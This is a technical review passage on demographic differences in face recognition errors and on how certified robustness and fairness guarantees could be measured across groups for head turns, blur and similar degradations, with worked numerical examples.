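Grother shows that false matches and false non-matches both become more common as yaw increases, but we cannot tell from an overall rise whether errors increase more steeply for some groups. NIST says that poor photographs may widen or narrow the gaps in false matches between groups, depending on the algorithm, and that nobody has fully characterised the effect.

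*Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) reports an experiment that degrades images of synthetic faces step by step, for example by turning the head or lowering the resolution, and measures false positive and false negative rates by race and sex. False positives were more common for Black people, and especially Black women, under many of the conditions, while White men often had the lowest rate. As the images got worse, these gaps shrank but the gaps in false negatives grew. Turned heads and low resolution caused especially large increases in false negatives for everyone, but more so for women and for Black and Asian people.

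A turned head does not necessarily change the similarity score more for these groups. Suppose the scores of genuine pairs follow a bell curve in each of two groups, with group A's average 3 standard deviations above the threshold and group B's 2.5 above it. Suppose also that turning the head lowers every score in both groups by 1.5 standard deviations.

| | Missed in group A | Missed in group B | Difference | Ratio |
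|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the camera | 0.13% | 0.62% | 0.5 points | 4.6 |
| Head turned | 6.7% | 15.9% | 9.2 points | 2.4 |

The difference between the groups grows almost twentyfold while the ratio falls by half, even though turning the head lowers both groups' scores equally. The difference matters more to travellers because it determines how many extra people the gate turns away. Studies should report it along with the drop in score, which is more useful to an engineer checking whether the network handles turned heads worse in one group.

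The same effect can hide inequality between groups on easy images. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* points out that genuine and impostor scores are far apart in every group when the photographs are good. This leaves hardly any errors to compare.

That study also checked the effect of image quality on seven openly available systems. The false match rate of the highest group was 2.8 to 3.6 times that of the lowest on ordinary photographs, and 3.2 to 3.9 times at the quality of a surveillance camera. The gap hardly changed, whereas it shrank in the police-image experiment. Both results can be right. Degradation may push the scores of all impostor pairs far below the threshold, so that false matches disappear for everyone and the gap closes. But poor images of different people may instead get high similarity scores, and then false matches persist.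 Grother gives an example in which a face of only 32 by 24 pixels got a high similarity score when compared with a larger picture of someone else.

### Blur, resolution and sunglasses in searches

Bhatta, Pangelinan and King (2023), in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, found that blur and low resolution can greatly increase how often a search returns the wrong person. Under these conditions, the gap between men and women was much larger than the gap between African-American and Caucasian people. They also warn that the comparison depends on how many people and images of each group are in the collection, as it does in the NIST tests.

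*Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) tested sunglasses combined with either blur or low resolution, for Caucasian men and women. The blur and low resolution were each set to harm accuracy about as much as sunglasses did. Compared with a single problem, either combination nearly doubled the shift in same-person scores and nearly tripled the shift in different-person scores, for both sexes and both recognition models. In one comparison, with sunglasses and low resolution, the shift was 0.336 for women and 0.333 for men.

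The combination thus moved the scores of men and women by almost the same amount. With sunglasses and blur, one of the models still ranked the wrong person first for 4.5% of the women's photographs. If men's and women's error rates differ under such conditions, where their scores started may matter more than how far the change moved them, as in the bell-curve example.

### Modelling the lowest scores

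Errors come from genuine pairs with very low scores and impostor pairs with very high ones. A regression for the average score can miss what makes these scores extreme. In July 2026, Therezien and colleagues published a method that models the extremes directly. For each pair of photographs, it predicts the score below which a chosen share of similar pairs falls, such as 5%.

The method trains a small neural network with an asymmetric penalty. For the 5% level, the penalty is 0.95 times the error when the true score is below the prediction, and 0.05 times the error when it is above. The total penalty is smallest when 5% of the scores are below the prediction. The network's inputs are the sum and the difference of each attribute across the two photographs, such as their combined image quality and the age gap between them. The order of the photographs therefore doesn't affect the prediction.

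Therezien and colleagues applied this to 125,052 genuine and 1,149,498 impostor pairs. Using the attributes reduced the penalty by 37% for the lowest 5% of genuine scores and by 22% for the highest 1% of impostor scores, compared with predicting the same value for every pair. Low genuine scores were associated with large age gaps and poor image quality, and high impostor scores with poor image quality and similar hair length.

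These effects are measured across all pairs, so they do not show whether poor quality affects one group more than another. The method could show this if researchers included each person's group and head angle among the attributes. They could then compare how far the predicted 5% level falls between 0 and 30 degrees in each group. Unlike a comparison of error rates, this would not depend on the operator's threshold.

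### Changing one attribute at a time

In ordinary photographs, attributes are correlated. If pictures of one group happen to have worse lighting, researchers may mistake an effect of the lighting for an effect of the group. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, avoided this by using a generator to change pose, lighting, expression and demographic appearance separately. They made 10,200 synthetic faces, combined them into 48,000 pairs, and collected 555,000 human judgements of the faces' attributes and of whether two pictures seemed to show the same person. Three research models were less accurate for faces that looked Black or East Asian.

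The observers can notice if the generator has changed the person along with the pose, in which case the researchers need not count the model's answer as an error. But people are imperfect judges of strangers' faces. Grother lists faces from an unfamiliar demographic group among the cases where algorithms do far better than humans, so the observers' backgrounds could affect the results.

Groups may also rank differently by false match rate on synthetic faces than on real ones. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* compared the two rankings. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is identical, was 0.75 for edited pictures (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.93) and 0.57 for surveillance stills. Synthetic faces are therefore useful for identifying which groups may have a problem, but less useful for measuring its size.

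### Earlier studies of unequal robustness

Two older studies looked at unequal robustness in related tasks. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda et al., 2021) studied classifiers, including some that label faces by attributes such as race or gender. It estimated how far each image was from the decision boundary, using adversarial attacks to find upper bounds on the distance and randomised smoothing to find lower bounds. In almost all cases, images from some groups were closer to the boundary than images from others, a difference that comparing accuracy alone could miss.

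*Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley et al., 2022) tested commercial and academic face detectors on photographs altered with noise, blur and other corruptions. Errors were generally more common for people who were older, had darker skin or looked masculine, and for dimly lit photographs. In face recognition, by contrast, women tend to have higher error rates. A gate has to detect a face before it can compare it, so it could fail men more often at detection and women more often at comparison.

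Later research, such as the work by Bhatta and colleagues and the police-image experiment, studies recognition rather than detection and attribute labels. But it measures error rates at chosen levels of degradation, not the distance to the decision boundary.

### Why do the groups differ?

Several explanations are compatible with one another, and the evidence suggests that each accounts for part of the gap.

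**Training data.** NIST attributes the gaps in false match rates to developers who did not train their algorithms on diverse faces or train them to produce equal rates. The best evidence comes from comparing developers. In 2019, NIST found that some Chinese algorithms had low false match rates on East Asian faces, the reverse of the usual pattern, and Grother still reports this for some Chinese algorithms in 2026. Every algorithm was tested on the same faces, so the faces alone cannot explain the gap. But a developer's country is only a rough guide to its training data. A stronger test would be to train the same network on several different mixtures of faces.

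False matches happen mainly between people whose faces are alike. In Grother's chart for men aged 20 to 35, the Innovatrics algorithm falsely matched two men born in Ghana in about 1 of 1,550 comparisons, but a man born in Ghana and one born in Poland in no more than about 1 in a million. These rates show which faces the network places close together, but not whether the faces themselves are hard to tell apart. A network with little training on Ghanaian faces might rely on features that many Ghanaian men share and fail to use those that distinguish them.

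Hair may explain part of the difference between the sexes. *Frequency Matters* (2025) lists face size and the part of the face that hair covers among the causes that earlier studies identified. Therezien and colleagues found that similar hair length raises impostor scores. This also suggests that hair contributes to the difference, since two women probably both have long hair more often than two men do.

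Exposure and camera position mostly affect false non-matches. NIST notes that poor lighting can underexpose dark skin and overexpose fair skin, and that a badly adjusted camera photographs very tall or short people at an angle. If a camera is 1.6 metres above the floor and a metre away, a traveller who looks straight ahead with eyes at 1.8 metres appears with a pitch of about 11 degrees. That is more than twice the 5 degrees that Grother gives as the limit for a well-posed photograph. Taller groups would then be rejected more often even if the network tolerated pitch equally well for everyone. Moving the camera would help more reliably than retraining the network.

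Sirotin (2021) reports a test of one recognition algorithm with 11 camera systems. Genuine scores were higher when the face appeared lighter in the picture, by an amount that depended on the camera system. Lightness predicted the scores better than race did. Some of what looks like racial bias in an algorithm may therefore come from the camera. Men had higher genuine scores than women, but only when the two photographs came from different days. This suggests that day-to-day changes, perhaps in hairstyle or make-up, contribute to the gap between the sexes.

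*Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) explains that one threshold for everyone produces different error rates across groups because their score distributions differ. If a group's genuine and impostor scores are all simply higher, the group will have more false matches and fewer missed matches. Giving that group its own threshold would bring both rates close to those of other groups, but NIST points out that a system usually has no way to adjust to the person in the photograph.

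Such a shift cannot explain the police-image results for Black women, who tended to have higher rates of both types of error. A separate threshold for them would lower one rate only by raising the other. Their genuine and impostor scores must overlap more than those of White men, at least on degraded synthetic faces, and only better images or a better network can separate the two sets of scores.

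## How could one show that certified tolerance differs between groups?

The evidence on demographic groups so far consists of measured error rates. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published certified results for a face recognition model separately for each group. Yuan and colleagues averaged their GCert bounds over 100 pairs of celebrity photographs, and Pérez and colleagues averaged their certified radii over 500 generated faces.

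The nearest precedent is *Fairness Through Robustness*, in which Nanda and colleagues computed certified radii by race and gender for classifiers that predict a person's age group, not their identity, from a photograph. In every network they tested, faces labelled "black" tended to have smaller radii than the rest, and faces labelled "asian" larger ones. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (2021) also reports certificates by group, but for simple models that make predictions from tables of personal data, and its certificates cover biased training records rather than changes to the input. In one of its experiments, the share of certified predictions was about 5% lower for Black men than for other groups.

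### Defining a group's tolerance

A natural measure is the mean certified fraction over a group's pairs of photographs:

group tolerance = (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ) / n

Here τᵢ is the fraction of pair i's latent segment on which the gate keeps its original answer. Certification gives a lower and an upper bound on τᵢ for each pair. The group tolerance lies between the mean of the lower bounds and the mean of the upper bounds.

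Same-person and different-person pairs need separate tolerance figures, because averaging them can hide a difference between groups. Suppose one group has a tolerance of 0.80 for same-person pairs and 1.00 for different-person pairs, while another has 0.90 for both. With equal numbers of each kind of pair, both groups average 0.90. But when people turn their heads, the system wrongly rejects more legitimate travellers in the first group and wrongly accepts more impostors in the second.

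The mean tolerance should include only pairs that the gate judges correctly before the change, since a stable wrong answer benefits no one. However, excluding the other pairs can inflate a group's mean. If the gate already rejects 10% of a group's genuine pairs when faces are seen from the front, the hardest pairs are left out, and the rest may seem unusually tolerant. A study should therefore report the starting error rate next to the tolerance.

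Yuan and colleagues could probably have made a first comparison with the data they had, because the CelebA photographs are labelled for apparent sex. Pérez and colleagues would have needed people or another classifier to assign their generated faces to groups.

### Subtracting one group's bounds from another's

The gap between two groups is smallest when the first group's tolerance is at its lower bound L and the second group's is at its upper bound U. It is largest in the opposite case:

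L_A − U_B ≤ gap ≤ U_A − L_B

| Bounds for group A | Bounds for group B | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.92 | −0.02 to 0.16 |
| 0.93 to 0.94 | 0.84 to 0.87 | 0.06 to 0.10 |

The first row does not establish which group has the higher tolerance, even though group A's bounds look better. The second row proves that group A's tolerance is higher by 0.06 to 0.10 on the sampled pairs.

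The uncertainty about the gap between two groups is the sum of the two groups' uncertainties. GCert's bounds for changes to the eyes were 9.4 percentage points apart. If each group had bounds that far apart, the possible gaps would span almost 19 points, and the midpoints of the two intervals would have to differ by more than 9.4 points to prove a gap. If the bounds were 0.2 points apart, as GenProve achieved on attribute detectors, the midpoints would only have to differ by more than 0.2 points.

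Overlapping bounds do not prove that two groups are equal either. Showing that they differ by at most 0.02 requires the whole range of possible differences to lie between −0.02 and 0.02.

### How many pairs?

A proven gap on the sampled pairs may still be an accident of who was in the sample. Hoeffding's inequality limits this error without any assumption about how tolerance varies from person to person. At 95% confidence, the mean of n independent pairs is within

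√( ln(40) / (2n) )

of the group's true mean. For 100 pairs the margin is about 0.14 either way, and a margin of 0.02 takes about 4,600 pairs.

With 100 pairs per group, the proven gap of 0.06 to 0.10 in the sample becomes −0.21 to 0.37 for the wider population, a useless range because it includes zero. With 4,600 pairs per group, the range narrows to 0.02 to 0.14. Its lower end holds with 95% confidence, because only two sampling errors could make it wrong, each with a probability of at most 2.5%.

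Researchers who only want to know whether a gap exists can apply the inequality directly to the difference between the groups, which would take about 830 pairs per group in this example. Standard approximations need even fewer. If the certified fractions had a standard deviation of 0.2, about 380 pairs would give an approximate margin of 0.02.

The pairs must be independent, so each person should appear in only one. A hundred people can form 4,950 different-person pairs, but one unusual face would affect 99 of them.

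Comparing many groups increases the risk of finding a gap by chance. A margin of 0.02 that holds for all 50 of NIST's groups at once requires about 9,500 pairs per group, or 475,000 in total. GenProve needed roughly 30 seconds per pair on small networks. At that rate, certifying all the pairs would take 165 days on one graphics card.

### Gaps that have other causes

Even a proven gap with a small sampling error may come from the way the study represents faces rather than from the recognition model. Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that their generator's training data are presumably biased. A generator trained on few images of elderly East Asian women may give them smeared features or make them look like the people who are more common in its training data. This could lower the group's measured tolerance, or raise it if the generator blurs away the details that change as the head turns.

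Researchers can check whether the generator is causing a gap in certified tolerance between groups by reconstructing real photographs from every group and comparing the errors. They can then restrict the comparison to pairs that the generator reproduces equally well, or retrain the generator on equal numbers of faces from each group. If the gap disappears, the generator was probably responsible.

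Another problem is that GCert and Pérez and colleagues both measure changes in units of latent space, and a segment of the same length may turn some heads further than others. Suppose a segment of length 2 turns the head by 40 degrees in one group and by 30 in another, and the gate accepts everyone up to 24 degrees. The gate then tolerates 60% of the segment in the first group and 80% in the second, although it treats the two groups identically. Researchers can correct for this by estimating the head angle along each segment and ending every segment at the same angle. The angle estimator must be equally accurate for all groups, which they can test on photographs with measured angles.

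A direction that turns the head may also change skin tone or apparent sex. If it lightens dark skin but leaves light skin alone, the certificate covers two changes in one group and only one in the other. Attribute detectors like the one Mirman and colleagues used can reveal these unintended changes. Researchers could also change skin tone alone, by the amount it changes during the turn, and measure how much of the gap between groups that explains. Pérez and colleagues' certificates are especially hard to sort by group because the researchers deliberately vary apparent gender and age, so a face near the border between two groups may cross it inside the certified region.

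As with error rates, using the same decision threshold for every group can produce a gap in tolerance even if turning the head affects every group's scores equally. Suppose the threshold is 0.34, and genuine pairs start at a similarity of 0.60 in one group and 0.50 in another. If each degree of turn lowers the similarity by 0.01, the gate accepts the first group up to 26 degrees and the second up to 16. These limits cover 87% and 53% of a 30-degree turn.

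That gap affects the travellers, but training the network on more images of turned heads from the second group might not be the best remedy. Comparing pairs with the same starting similarity would show whether turning the head lowers similarity more in one group than in the other.

Finally, a group can appear to have lower tolerance only because its bounds are looser. If two groups both have a true tolerance of 0.90, but the bounds are 0.89 to 0.91 for one and 0.75 to 0.97 for the other, comparing only the lower bounds gives a false gap of 0.14. This could happen if the generator's curves bend more for one group, so that GenProve has to merge more pieces into boxes. Publishing both bounds reveals the problem, and more computing time can tighten the looser ones.

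Certified radii from randomised smoothing are more vulnerable to this because they are only lower bounds. Nanda and colleagues tested how often such radii show the correct direction of a gap, using a simple model for which they could compute each image's exact distance to the decision boundary. They compared 151 subsets of images, defined by class, race or gender, with the remaining images. The smoothing radii gave the correct direction for 101 subsets (67%), and upper bounds from attacks gave it for 125 (83%). To prove a gap with certified radii, researchers would need to show that the radii for one group exceed the distances at which attacks succeed in the other, using the same smoothed model for both.

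### Why an average guarantee can hide a weak group

Some guarantees hold only on average over all inputs. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the thousands of model runs that smoothing needs with a test that adds noise to a picture once and approves the model's answer if its score exceeds a threshold. They set this threshold with a few hundred calibration pictures so that, on average, the test approves an answer that a small change can flip for at most 5% of future pictures. On ImageNet, this reduced the number of model runs needed to certify a picture from 1,950 to one.

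Such a guarantee is called marginal, and it need not hold within any particular class or subpopulation. If a group makes up 5% of travellers, the gate could wrongly approve every member of that group and still meet the 5% limit, provided it made no such errors for anyone else.

Zargarbashi and colleagues report that errors were unevenly spread across classes. To keep false approvals below 5% on altered pictures, their method has to meet a stricter limit on unaltered ones, about 3.0% for changes of size 0.12 and 1.6% for changes of size 0.25. At both sizes, four of the ten CIFAR10 classes exceeded the stricter limit. Trucks were the worst, at 3.5% and 2.6%. At size 0.12, 12% of the test's approvals for pictures of cats and deer were false. On ImageNet, the rate at that size was 4.3% in the worst 100 classes and zero in the best 100.

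They suggest a separate threshold for each class as a remedy. The same would work for demographic groups if the system knew each traveller's group, but each group would need its own calibration pictures. For changes of size 0.25, the method approves nothing with fewer than 62 pictures, and the share of inputs it can approve stops growing at about 500 pictures. Fifty groups would therefore need at least 3,100 pictures, and preferably about 25,000.

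GenProve's bounds avoid this problem because they hold for each pair separately, so researchers can regroup them afterwards. A published average can still hide a large difference between groups. If a tenth of the pairs belong to a group with a tolerance of 0.60 and the rest have 0.98, the average is 0.94.

The average certified radius, which Pérez and colleagues report, is even less informative. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, show that it strongly rewards improvements on easy inputs. In a test with two groups of equal size and 100,000 noisy copies of each face, a model that recognises everyone in the first group on every copy and never recognises anyone in the second has an average radius of 1.9σ. A model that recognises everyone on 90% of the copies has an average radius of only about 1.3σ, although it is clearly the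 better choice for a border gate.

Sun, Mao and colleagues found that training methods designed to increase certified radii made models worse on hard pictures than simple training with noise did. They recommend publishing the distribution of vote shares instead of the average radius. Publishing a separate distribution for each group would show whether the hard faces are concentrated in some groups.

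### Smoothing can weaken some groups more than others

Randomised smoothing can also create differences that the original model did not have, or enlarge existing ones. For example, the original model might recognise one person when a single attribute, such as pose, changes by up to 1 in either direction, and another person when it changes by up to 0.6. The table shows the results for the smoothed model at three noise levels.

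| σ | Votes, first person | Certified radius | Votes, second person | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.99% | 0.96 | 98.4% | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 95.4% | 0.84 | 77.0% | 0.37 |
| 1 | 68.3% | 0.48 | 45.1% | none |

At σ = 0.5, the second person's certified radius is less than half the first's, although the second person's true extent is 60% of the first's. At σ = 1, most of the random changes take the second person outside the region where the model recognises them, so they get no certificate.

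Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the bounded regions a smoothed model assigns to a class shrink and eventually vanish as the noise grows. They measured the effect on CIFAR10, using networks trained with the same amount of noise.

| σ | Accuracy, worst class | Accuracy, best class | Average radius, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.34 |
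| 0.5 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 1.07 |
| 2 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 1.40 |

The certificates of correctly classified pictures grow while accuracy on the worst class falls almost to zero. Cats did particularly badly. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) attributes this to cat pictures lying mostly in bounded regions, which shrink, while ship pictures lie in regions that expand. It calls the disparity "a serious fairness issue". Training with noise does not necessarily solve the problem, but results are worse without it, with more than three quarters of the classes at zero accuracy when σ = 0.5.

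In *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked at certificates instead of accuracy. At σ = 0.5, a standard smoothed model gave correct answers with a certified radius of at least 0.5 for 41.4% of CIFAR10 pictures overall, but for only 14% in the worst class. Each class had only 50 pictures, so the lowest of the ten rates would fall below the average by chance even if every class had the same true rate. But it would typically be about 31%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 14%.

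Their remedy uses a table of how often the model mistakes each class for each other class. They prove a bound on the worst class's error that depends on the table's largest eigenvalue, a number that summarises how strongly the mistakes reinforce one another. During training, they give more weight to the mistakes that contribute most to this eigenvalue. This raised the share of certified pictures in the worst class from 14% to 20% and left the overall share almost unchanged, at 41.2%. But the worst class has 50 pictures, so the improvement is three more certified pictures.

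The mechanism described for animals and vehicles could also apply to demographic groups in face recognition. In a search, each enrolled person is a class. Where false matches within a group are common, the network places that group's members close together, so each person's region is probably small. That group would then lose more votes under smoothing than other groups would. Nobody appears to have measured this for identity. The closest evidence comes from *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026), a paper on altering images to correct a model's errors on a subgroup. In its experiments, smoothing with σ = 0.25 lowered accuracy on the targeted subgroup in all four collections, including the faces in FairFace. The paper does not report whether other subgroups lost less accuracy.

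A study that uses smoothing to compare tolerance between groups should therefore repeat the comparison at several noise levels and include the unsmoothed model's accuracy for each group. If the gap between groups grows with the noise level σ, smoothing is at least partly responsible.

Choosing the noise level separately for each face may reduce the damage. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that this is valid as long as the level stays constant within the certified region. In the two-person example, lowering the second person's σ from 1 to 0.25 would give them a radius of 0.53 instead of no certificate. But less noise also lowers the largest radius anyone can obtain, so a group that needs weak noise might get certificates for all its members and still have smaller radii than other groups.

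## What would a fairness guarantee for face recognition have to promise?

A minimum tolerance for every group, combined with a limit on each group's false matches, would suit face recognition better than a guarantee that the answer stays the same when a protected attribute such as skin tone changes. Researchers have certified the second kind of guarantee for tasks such as smile detection, but it fits face recognition poorly because apparent sex and skin tone help to tell people apart.

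### Certifying that an attribute makes no difference

Individual fairness means that a model treats similar people similarly. Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, certify it for photographs of faces. They count two faces as similar if they differ only in a chosen attribute, such as skin tone. Their method, LASSI, works as follows:

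1. An encoder turns the photograph into a latent vector z. The generator is a normalising flow, a network that runs in both directions, so it can reproduce the photograph exactly.
2. The software finds a direction a for the attribute. For pale skin, it takes the average latent vector of faces with pale skin and subtracts the average of the others. The similar faces lie on the latent segment z + t·a, with t between −1 and 1.
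3. Engineers train a second network to turn latent vectors into lists of 512 features. The training penalises differences between the features of faces on the same segment.
4. Center smoothing, the method of Kumar and Goldstein, gives a distance d₁. The smoothed features of every face on the segment lie within d₁ of the original face's features.
5. Randomised smoothing gives the final classifier a certified radius d₂ around the original features. If d₁ is smaller than d₂, every face on the segment gets the same answer, apart from a small chance of error.

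Peychev and colleagues tested a smile detector on 312 celebrity photographs. The table compares LASSI with ordinary training, in per cent.

| Attribute that changes | Accuracy, ordinary | Certified, ordinary | Accuracy, LASSI | Certified, LASSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale skin | 86.3 | 0.6 | 85.9 | 98.0 |
| Apparent youth | 86.3 | 38.2 | 86.3 | 98.8 |
| Blond hair | 86.3 | 3.4 | 86.4 | 94.7 |
| Heavy make-up | 86.3 | 0.4 | 85.6 | 91.3 |
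| Skin, youth and hair together | 86.2 | 0.0 | 85.5 | 86.5 |

They also trained a classifier to judge whether people in FairFace photographs are over 30, and varied the faces along a direction for the label "Black". LASSI raised the certified share from 5.7% to 95.0% and accuracy from 69% to 72%.

The low figures for ordinary training do not prove that those classifiers discriminate, since a certificate can fail for other reasons. The figures also depend on how the software finds the direction. With a second method of finding the direction for pale skin, the ordinary smile detector reached 34.0% instead of 0.6%. With the same method, adding generated faces to the training data gave 90.3%, close to LASSI's 98.8%. The first direction may have changed other attributes that often accompany pale skin, although the two segments may also differ in how much they change the face. As with GCert, the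 proof covers only the generator's version of the change, and Peychev and colleagues acknowledge that it may not always carry over to the real world.

LASSI extends a method for tables of personal data from *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020). A regulator first defines which people count as similar, for example those who differ only in race and slightly in income. One organisation then turns each record into features and proves a limit on how far apart the features of similar people can be. A second organisation proves that its classifier's answer doesn't change within that distance, without having to know the regulator's rule. These proofs hold with certainty, but the networks that produced the features had at most one hidden layer of 20 neurons. On census data, under one such rule, the share of people with a fairness proof rose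 from 47.5% to 97.6%, while accuracy fell from 83.3% to 81.3%.

Ruoss and colleagues warn that a model can satisfy individual fairness while treating everyone equally badly. A smile detector that always outputs "no smile" would pass every test in the table.

More recent methods build the guarantee into training or add it afterwards. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, start with a network that a tool has proved fair, then update it only in ways that keep it fair. They cite an earlier study of 25 trained classifiers, in which a tool proved 19 unfair, could not decide on six and proved none fair. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, repair an existing network. They bound its features over all people similar to a known victim of bias, then use a solver to adjust the last layer until all these people provably get the same answer.

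Both methods treat sex or race as a separate entry in a table, but photographs have no such entry. *FairNVT* (2026) works on images and adds noise only to the part of a network's features that carries the protected attribute. But as of December 2026, no successor to LASSI appears to have certified individual fairness for face recognition.

### Should a recogniser ignore apparent sex and skin tone?

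Hiring software should not treat applicants differently because they look male or female. Boetius and colleagues point out that such software can pass a test of individual fairness simply by never receiving the protected attribute, and that this is not enough to make it fair. A face recogniser cannot avoid receiving the attribute, because it is visible in the photograph, and may need it to tell people apart. Suppose a man presents his sister's passport at an automated border gate, and the two look so alike that apparent sex may be the clearest difference between them. If a certificate guaranteed that the gate's decision never changed as her face was made more masculine, the gate might have to admit him.

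In *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity*, Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020) measured how much commercial algorithms depend on information about sex and race. They ran five algorithms on photographs of 333 volunteers and used principal component analysis to split the similarity scores into 333 patterns. On average, 14 of these patterns clearly grouped people by sex and race, and the grouping accounted for 10% of the variation in scores. Removing those patterns reduced the extra similarity between strangers of the same sex and race, but it also made same-person and different-person scores harder to separate.

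A recogniser could therefore probably work without this information, but less accurately. Howard and colleagues removed the patterns from finished scores, so a network trained without them might lose less accuracy. But *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks trained to remove demographic information often lose accuracy too.

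Yuan and colleagues suggest using GCert to certify fairness by changing attributes such as gender. They expect this to be straightforward but have not tried it. This approach would suit a smile detector, but in face verification, changing the apparent sex in only one of the two photographs may turn a genuine pair into an impostor pair, in which case the answer should change.

A better test would change both photographs together. If their latent vectors are z₁ and z₂, and s is the direction for apparent sex, the test would cover the pairs

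(z₁ + t·s, z₂ + t·s), for t from 0 to some maximum.

When two photographs are changed in the same way, they should still match if they show the same person and still not match if they show different people. The changed pairs form a straight line in the combined latent space, so GenProve could bound the tolerated fraction for a network like the one in the GCert experiment. If the network matched two photographs of one person when that person looked male but not when they looked female, this would be evidence of unequal treatment.

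Someone would have to check that the generator did not also change other attributes, such as hair length. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) describes such a check for faces edited with instructions like "turn the woman into a man". Five annotators judged whether the apparent sex had changed and whether the other attributes had stayed the same.

The attacks by Pérez and colleagues show that small changes in apparent gender rarely fool ArcFace or the two FaceNet models. When the attack could change five attributes at once, it used the smallest share of its budget on gender for ArcFace, and the second smallest for both FaceNet models. This does not show that the models ignore gender, because gender also had the smallest budget. A larger change might fool them more often, since the attack that could exceed the budgets relied most on gender for two of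 the three models. The result also does not show whether the models recognise men and women equally well, because it is not separated by group.

### Four possible guarantees

Instead of requiring the recogniser to ignore an attribute, a regulator could require it to work well for every group. There are at least four ways to define this:

- **Equal tolerance:** the gate accepts genuine travellers from every group over the same fraction of a head turn.
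- **Equal false non-match rates:** the gate wrongly rejects the same share of genuine travellers in every group.
- **Equal false match rates:** an impostor has the same chance of success in every group.
- **Minimum tolerance:** the gate accepts genuine travellers from every group over at least, say, 90% of a 30-degree turn.

These guarantees can conflict. In the earlier example of two groups, genuine pairs start at a similarity of 0.60 in one (A) and 0.50 in the other (B), and lose 0.01 with each degree of head turn. Suppose impostor scores in both groups follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The table shows three ways to set the thresholds.

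| Thresholds | Largest turn, A | Largest turn, B | False matches, A | False matches, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 for both | 26° | 16° | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 0.34 for A, 0.24 for B | 26° | 26° | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 120 |
| 0.44 for A, 0.34 for B | 16° | 16° | 1 in 185,000 | 1 in 3,000 |

Loosening group B's threshold or tightening group A's makes tolerance equal. Loosening group B's also makes a false match in that group 24 times as likely. Tightening group A's rejects more people in group A without helping the travellers in group B who had the problem.

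Better training could help group B without raising the false match rate, as long as impostor scores did not change. If each degree of turn lowered the group's genuine scores by only 0.006, the gate would accept its members at turns of up to almost 27 degrees with the original threshold.

*Fairness in Biometrics* (2020) calls a system fair if every group has the same false match rate and the same false non-match rate at a given threshold. An existing network may be unable to meet this definition, even with a separate threshold for each group. Suppose genuine and impostor scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their averages are 6 apart in one group and 5 apart in another. If each group's threshold gives a false match rate of 0.1%, the false non-match rates are 0.2% and 2.8%.

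*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) compares ArcFace's scores for men and women in Caucasian, African American and Asian groups. In each group, women had higher impostor scores and lower genuine scores than men, and the two kinds of score were less well separated for women.

A minimum tolerance is easier to certify than equal tolerance, because it requires only a high enough lower bound for each group. A minimum also gives developers no reason to make the system worse for anyone. But a gate that admits everybody would meet the minimum, so each group also needs a maximum false match rate. Groups could still differ within these limits, and a regulator that considers those differences unfair would have to limit them separately.

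### At a phone, a border gate and a police search

A phone compares every face with its owner's. If it rejects the owner, they can enter a passcode, so unlocking for someone else is the more serious error. That person may well be a relative who looks similar. The most important promise is therefore a maximum false match rate within every group, followed by a minimum tolerance that keeps the phone convenient for everyone.

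At a border gate, where few travellers are impostors, a minimum tolerance and similar false non-match rates across groups matter most. Without them, the gate might send some groups to the manual desk much more often than others. The gate also needs a maximum false match rate for every group, because a thief could choose a passport from the group that the system protects least.

In a police search, a false match can make an innocent person a suspect, so it matters most that false match rates are very low and equal across groups, including for blurred pictures and turned heads. Howard and colleagues give the example of a most-wanted list made up mostly of men. A man who is not on the list is more likely than a woman to match somebody on it, just because he is male.

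Small differences between groups in the false match rate also grow in a large search. If each comparison has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false match, a search among 100,000 people produces at least one false match about 10% of the time. If the chance is three in a million, that rises to 26%. A minimum tolerance for genuine pairs would help police find the right person, but it would not protect people outside the collection.

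### Should each group have its own threshold?

Setting a separate threshold for each group can correct a simple shift in one group's scores without retraining the network. With such a shift, using one threshold for everyone would give the groups different error rates.

The main practical objection to separate thresholds is that the system has to know each person's group. Linghu and colleagues note that such thresholds often require demographic information during use and do not improve overall accuracy. A passport states its holder's sex and age but not their race, and many people do not fit into one racial category. If software guessed the group from the camera's picture, a turned head might change the guess and therefore the threshold, so a certificate would have to cover the guess as well as the comparison. Taking the group from the passport would avoid this, but a thief could still look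 for a passport whose holder belongs to a group with a loose threshold.

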